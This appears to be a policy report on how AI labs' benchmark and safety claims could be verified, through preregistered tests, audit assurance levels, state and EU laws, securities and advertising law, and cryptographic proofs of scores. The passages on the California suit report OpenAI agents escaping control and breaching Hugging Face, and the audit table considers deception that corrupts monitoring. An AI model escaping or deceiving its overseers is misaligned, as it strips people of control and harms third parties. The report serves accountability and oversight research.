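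Anthropic could not have included any of this in April, because the audit came three months later. By then the benchmark had nearly stopped being useful as a test. According to Ganhotra, the top score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it. A reporting standard that named particular benchmarks would be out of date before most labs had adopted it. The eleven fields describe how a lab ran a test, so they can stay in use after any one benchmark is dropped, and a lab could use the log of changes to attach a later audit to an old score. Few people do this upkeep voluntarily. Evaluation Cards have a field for whether a benchmark is still in good standing, and that field is empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection.

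### Registering tests in advance

The most serious objection to standard forms is that a lab could complete all eleven fields for the five tests it won and never mention the five it lost. Better forms don't solve this problem, and a detailed report may even worsen it by making a favorable selection of tests look thorough. ISED warns that overly rigid templates can encourage gaming.

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences deal with a similar temptation by registering a study before they know its results. An AI lab could file a dated list of the benchmarks it will run, the settings and number of attempts for each, and which scores will go in its main table. After testing, it would publish every result on the list and mark any benchmarks, settings or scores it had added or dropped. Leading on every registered test would then be far more impressive than leading on every test in a set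 picked afterwards from a longer list.

The idea has made little headway. STREAM's criteria include whether a lab registered the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong, but none of the three reports from 2025 even specified such conditions. Evaluation Cards have a space for a link to a registration, which is blank for every benchmark. Reuel and colleagues cite PREP-Eval, which Reuel helped develop as a protocol for AI tests, but labs would have to choose to use it.

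A lab worried that a public plan would reveal its priorities to rivals could publish a hash of the plan, as Anthropic did with its unpublished software flaws, and release the plan itself at launch. Registration would still allow last-minute changes of the kind Chen describes, as long as the lab recorded each one before seeing the new result.

It is harder to prove that the lab did not already know the results when it registered its plan. Labs test their models throughout training, so a lab could run thirty benchmarks in private, register the ten it liked and run them again. A dated plan does not rule this out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI models, has a registered plan with a time stamp from before the paper appeared online, but the time stamp alone can't show that the researchers wrote the plan before looking at the data. The paper also lists where they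 departed from the plan, which is a better reason to trust them.

Registration works best when the lab cannot take the test early. NIST launched a program in July 2026 that keeps its test data hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The program starts with models that interpret images as well as text. If a lab registered for such a test and the evaluator published every result, the lab could neither practice on the questions nor withdraw a bad score. Hidden questions are also more likely to stay out of training data. ISED thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large share of a test to get this benefit, so outsiders could inspect less of it for the kinds of faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

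Tests for dangerous capabilities need a different kind of registration, because the lab may prefer a low score. Before testing, the lab would write down how much effort it will put into getting the model to succeed and which result would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic had a figure of this kind for its virology tasks, where it treated scores above 0.80 as notable, but it still had to weigh them against other evidence. A fixed rule could easily give the wrong result for a new kind of model, so a lab could register its rule and still depart from it, provided it explained why. Outsiders would then know when a lab had changed its mind after seeing the results, though only someone with access to its records could confirm that it had run the tests as planned.

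## Audits, legal duties and complaints procedures

A registered test plan helps only if someone can check that the lab followed it, and the lab holds the records needed to check. An audit is an independent check of a lab's claims against its internal evidence, following a stated standard. No US law yet requires labs to have their benchmark scores audited. A lab can already lose money over a false claim, but the amount depends on whether the claim concerned catastrophic risk and whether customers or investors relied on it.

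### Four levels of audit

The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for outside auditors to verify labs' safety and security claims using information the public can't see. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write it. These organizations already assess labs and could get more work if audits became normal.

They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers know how far to trust an audit's conclusion.

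| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What an outsider can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, plus a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | The lab's own statements, which the auditor mostly takes on trust |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of test logs, computing records, decision records, staff in several teams | In the areas examined, the lab did what it said and did not cherry-pick results | Anything outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
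| AAL-3 | Years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The claim is very likely true, and no major training run was hidden | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The claim holds even if the lab is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that only AAL-1 was achievable immediately and that AAL-4 might be possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

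Suppose a lab tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score. An AAL-1 auditor could rerun the test on the released version and might get a lower score, but chance could explain the gap. The auditor would not know about the other nine versions, which an AAL-2 auditor could find in the test logs.

The chance of catching a misreported test depends on how many tests the auditor checks. If a lab has run 100 internal tests and misreported five, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 68% chance of catching at least one, or 97% if they check 50. But if the lab removes those five from the records it hands over, the auditor can't find them by sampling. At AAL-3, an auditor can compare the records with the lab's total use of computing power, which should reveal a large hidden training run. A benchmark run uses far less computing power, so it could easily go unnoticed in the total.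 Only AAL-4 is meant to catch hidden jobs that small.

An audit's findings can also be accurate for the system it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this "portfolio blindness", in which the auditor studies a well-behaved flagship product and misses a riskier internal model. Another is "configuration drift", in which the lab changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit. They want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold.

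They would also let auditors draw adverse conclusions when a lab refuses access without a good reason. This would have helped in the SWE-bench Pro dispute, where nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it had run a memorization screen. An auditor could have asked OpenAI and reported any refusal to answer.

METR's work at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in length and in its use of interviews and internal records, but METR measured the speed of research and did not check test scores. Nobody has yet done a public AAL-2 audit of the scores in a launch post. The proposal would not clearly require one, since it covers claims about safety and security, and would include a coding score only if a safety argument relied on it.

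### External review in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a narrower outside check. At least one outside organization must review a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the public version. A version is significantly redacted if its readers could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with the company's conclusions.

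Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, though that review may stay private. The company therefore largely controls the main trigger for a review, and it would not have to commission one if it wrongly concluded that a model was not highly capable. METR's reviews of the 2026 risk reports went beyond the minimum, because Anthropic had not declared any of the models highly capable.

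Anthropic also chooses the reviewer, but the trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organization must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success should not depend entirely on repeat business from Anthropic and similar companies. The people doing the review must not own shares in Anthropic or have close personal relationships with its staff.

The reviewer is entitled to see more of the report than the public. Anthropic may cut trade secrets, private details and dangerous information from the public version, but the reviewer's version may omit only what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days, including an opinion on whether the redactions were justified. The reviewer can't reveal confidential information but is otherwise free to criticize the report or Anthropic's conduct.

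The reviewer assesses the report's argument more than the evidence behind it. The reviewer gets the full report, and Anthropic expects to answer follow-up questions, but the policy gives the reviewer no right to inspect test logs or run the model. If an evaluation in the report were wrong, a reviewer might notice that the result looked odd but would have trouble proving it wrong. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment. About once a year, a separate outside party checks whether the company followed its own main procedures, but does not judge whether its conclusions were right.

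### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that a lab chooses and pays has a reason to report favorably on it. The best evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

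The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI lab's judgment about risk. Even so, the result is a strong argument against letting labs choose and pay their own auditors without any other control.

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for auditors at higher levels. At AAL-1, an auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, it must also avoid depending on one client, publish its terms of engagement, and make staff wait before moving between auditor and lab. At AAL-3, someone other than the lab must pay for the audit. They also propose an official body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one the United States created for financial auditors in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

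METR and Transluce avoid the payment problem by working inside the labs without a fee, but each lab still decides whom to invite back. A fund that all the labs paid into, with a separate body assigning the auditors, would deal with both problems and come closest to what worked in Gujarat.

### What the laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later, according to the New York State Legislature. The European Union's AI Act also binds American labs that offer their models in the EU. Companies can meet the EU act's safety duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

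| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Claims covered | Catastrophic risk, how the lab manages it, compliance with its own framework | The same | Assessments of "systemic" risks, in a report to the regulator |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office to receive reports | European Commission, through its AI Office |
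| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's central rule on honesty forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its management (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws). A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

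An inflated coding score therefore doesn't break either state law unless the lab uses it in a claim about catastrophic risk. A false claim that a model can or can't help with a biological weapon could break both, because the rule covers misleading statements in either direction. The same rule would apply if a lab invented a danger to advertise its model, as Altman's phrase "fear-based marketing" might suggest. However, outside tests have since supported much of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview.

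The rule exempts statements that a lab made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A California State Assembly analysis lists the exemption among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York made a similar cut, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The exemption protects honest mistakes, but it will also make selective reporting hard to punish. For example, Anthropic's public and private statements about its research speed left different impressions but were consistent with the same estimate. If a prosecutor called the public statement misleading, Anthropic would have an obvious good-faith defense.

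Both states also require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, a developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement, which it can include in a system card. Neither law requires developers to report the number of attempts, the reasoning effort or a confidence interval. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator might be able to compare it with the public version.

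Competitors cannot sue under either law. Only California's attorney general can recover SB 53's penalty, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly creates no right for private parties to sue. The penalties in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. For a company that size, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue and about as much as a single AAL-2 audit might cost. A company with $10 billion in revenue would risk up to $1 million for one violation in California and up to $300 million in Europe.

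Signatories to Europe's Code must provide much more evidence. Before putting a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory must normally send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and gives its evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any reports by independent outside evaluators. The Commission can fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request. But the public sees at most a summary of the report, so a rival that wants to rely on it has to trust the regulator's reading.

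Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which must show its compliance in some other way.

Rules against misleading statements could lead labs to say less. A commenter in the online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that any remark about catastrophic risk is now legally risky, so silence is safer. This argument is plausible for interviews and blog posts, which no law requires. It is weaker for system cards, because a large developer that left out its risk assessments would break another part of the law.

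SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, but only if their work involves the risk of serious safety incidents and they report to certain people, including the attorney general, federal authorities and managers. Outside evaluators aren't on the list, so the protection might not have covered the three researchers OpenAI dismissed for allegedly sharing information with an outside organization.

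### The allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. In September the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year by leaving out information, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its duties in California and Europe. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not include these tiers.

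OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed all three models under its older Preparedness Framework, which produced Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. That answers part of the complaint, but the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess loss of control, a danger that had just become prominent because OpenAI's agents had escaped. There appears to have been no public ruling on either accusation by early December.

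Anyone could check the September accusation by searching the cards for the promised tiers. Checking an allegation that OpenAI had put a model in the wrong tier would have required internal evidence. Disclosure laws are much easier to enforce against omissions than against bad judgment.

SB 53 was less useful after the Hugging Face breach itself. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days (New York will allow 72 hours), but most of the categories in the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the breach fell outside the law and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, regards the narrower wording as a mistake.

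California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used older laws. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). Bonta also said his office was looking closely at Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The state sued OpenAI on November 16.

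In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested dangerous models in secure, constantly monitored environments. The state says OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the company later admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. No court has ruled on the allegations.

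The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers all misleading business statements, while SB 53 is limited to catastrophic risk. Its maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation is lower than SB 53's, but a court may count a statement to many customers as many violations. The case could therefore become a more important test of what labs may say about safety than any case under SB 53. It also lets the state demand internal records, which competitors and most outside evaluators don't have.

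### Claims made to investors

Securities law matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. It covers any claim that is important to investors, so a misleading coding score could lead to a lawsuit if it appeared in a document for investors, even though the state AI laws don't cover such scores.

The strictest rule applies to the registration statement, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document contains a false statement of an important fact, or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the error or omission. The company's directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, so they have their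 own reason to ask where a score came from.

The sums can be far larger than SB 53's penalties. Suppose a lab sells $20 billion of shares and their price falls by 10% when investors learn that an important claim was misleading. Buyers could seek up to $2 billion, which is 2,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. The company could reduce that amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall.

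A launch post is harder to challenge in court. SEC Rule 10b-5 covers misleading statements outside the registration statement, but investors must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. In a 1998 case about the drug company Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court held that the rule could cover even technical advertisements in medical journals, because analysts might use them to value the shares. The investors eventually lost because they could not show that the company had known of the problem with its drug when it advertised. AI launch posts likewise reach both technical readers and financial analysts.

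In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, but a half-truth, which misleads by what it omits, can. A lab that published no ARC-AGI-3 score would be silent. A lab that gave investors Astra's 99.9% as evidence of its lead, without the 62.7% from the Standard harness, could at least be accused of a half-truth. It could answer that the score was real, that ARC Prize had published both, and that investors care more about revenue. Courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts, such as calling a model the world's most intelligent, as sales talk that no reasonable investor relies on.

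In March 2024 the SEC settled two early AI cases that involved cruder claims than benchmark results. The investment firms Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI in certain ways.

Securities law protects safety commitments poorly. Investors can usually sue only after the share price falls, and if a lab understates a danger, the price may not fall until something goes wrong. A rival lab has no claim unless it bought shares. Even if a suit goes ahead, the ruling could come years after the model has left the market.

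### When one company challenges another's advertising

American companies have a cheaper way to dispute one another's claims. The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs, hears complaints about national advertising from competitors and others, and opens cases of its own. A competitor pays a fee and explains why it thinks an advertisement is misleading. The advertiser must then show that it had good evidence for every message consumers would reasonably take from the advertisement, including implied ones.

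The advertiser can show trade secrets to NAD without showing them to the challenger, as long as it gives the challenger a summary. NAD then publishes its conclusion and may recommend that the advertiser change or drop the claim. Either side can appeal to a separate review board. NAD can't impose a fine, but it can refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take legal action, if an advertiser refuses to take part or comply.

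NAD has already reviewed advertising for AI products. Microsoft had advertised that between 67% and 75% of users said its Copilot assistant made them more productive. In June 2025 NAD found that the study measured how productive people felt, so it did not support a claim about what they produced. Two months earlier, NAD had objected to Apple's use of "available now" for AI features it had not yet released. Both companies disagreed with some of NAD's conclusions but agreed to follow its recommendations. Both cases came from NAD's own monitoring. No published decision appears to involve one leading lab challenging another's benchmark score.

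Government agencies have examined performance figures more closely. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas accused Pieces Technologies, which sells AI summaries to hospitals, of advertising a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000 that was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. If it advertises such a rate, the settlement requires it to explain what the rate means and how it was calculated. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of claiming 98% accuracy for a program that detects AI-written text, when independent testing had found 53% on general writing. The settlement requires Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims. Reuel and Hardy found that OpenAI's card for Astra lacked almost exactly the kind of explanation that the Texas settlement requires.

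NAD's rule that advertisers must support their own claims would suit the disputes between labs. xAI's chart for Grok 3 compared a vote among 64 answers with a single answer from OpenAI's o3-mini. If OpenAI had challenged the chart before NAD, xAI would have had to show that the comparison supported the message readers took from it, and labelling the method might not have been enough. OpenAI would not have had to prove that Grok was worse. In the OSWorld dispute, each lab would have had to produce the settings that neither published in full.

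A competitor who goes to court has a harder task, because the Lanham Act, the federal law on false advertising, requires them to prove that a claim is false or misleading. But if an advertisement claims that tests prove something, the challenger can win by showing that the tests don't support the conclusion, as a federal appeals court held in *Castrol v. Quaker State* (1992). That rule would apply to many launch posts. The same court's ruling in *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013) protects conclusions about unsettled science in published research, and a lab might argue that a system card deserves similar protection.

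An ordinary NAD case can take months, and the fast track, which takes about 20 business days, handles only simple issues. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and Opus 5 in July, so NAD could easily decide a case about one model after its replacement came out. NAD would also need expert help to judge harnesses and contamination, and it could not easily treat a risk report as an advertisement.

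Labs may also avoid complaining because a lab that challenged a rival's chart could expect a challenge to its own, and most labs have published something they would rather not defend. Fear of retaliation doesn't always prevent complaints, though. Mobile phone companies have fought at NAD for years over claims about their networks. Companies can also turn the complaints process into advertising. NAD's rules forbid companies from using its decisions for promotion, but in 2025 AT&T ran a campaign about how often NAD had told T-Mobile to correct its claims. When BBB National Programs told AT&T to stop, AT&T sued, arguing that it was entitled to state public facts.

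For AI, the most useful part to copy would be the duty to produce evidence when a competitor makes a specific complaint. A specialized panel could handle trade secrets as NAD does and publish a short decision next to the disputed score. Most of the large labs would have to agree to this in advance, and a regulator would have to be willing to pursue those that ignored the panel.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

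A lab could also use technical means to prove that a particular model produced a particular score. One method uses secure hardware, a protected area of a chip that runs a program without letting the computer's owner read or change it. The lab loads the model, the benchmark and the grading program into this area. The chip computes a hash of each, runs the test, and signs a statement that links the hashes to the score. Readers can check the signature with the chipmaker's public key. This works without the lab revealing the model or the benchmark's owner showing the lab the questions.

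Confidential computing adds little to the cost of running a model. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model, and almost none for the largest models tested. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tested a related system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

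The reader has to trust the chip, which is a serious weakness when the chip is in the lab's own building. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server uses less than $1,000 of equipment to steal the secret keys used to sign these statements. A lab that stole the keys from its own machines could sign a score that no model had achieved. Running the test in a data center the lab doesn't control would reduce this risk.

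The other method relies on a mathematical proof instead of trust in hardware. This zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The lab first publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) without disclosing them. It then runs the test and produces a proof that a model with those weights gave the answers. South, Camuto and colleagues set out such a scheme for benchmark scores in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models using zkSNARKs* (2024).

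These proofs are quick to check but take a lot of computation to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that proving one pass of about 2,000 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving one of the UK AI Security Institute's 100-million-token cyber attempts would take 50,000 proofs and almost a year and a half on the same hardware, and the leading models are probably far larger. Later systems may be faster, but the method suits short tests of small models much better than long tasks by agents.

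Neither method can show that the score means what the lab implies. The model may have memorized the answers, or the harness may suit it better than its rivals. Customers may get a different version of the model, unless the lab also attaches a signed statement to the product they use. xAI's Grok 3 chart compared results from 64 attempts with results from one, and a valid proof for every number would not have fixed that mismatch.

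A proof also covers only the runs that a lab chooses to prove. Secure hardware could number every run and publish the count, so that a lab could not discard nine results and keep the tenth without anyone knowing. But the lab could still try all ten versions on ordinary machines first, then run only the best one on the secure hardware. Preventing this would require either accounting for the lab's other computers, which takes an AAL-4 audit, or keeping the questions hidden until the official run.
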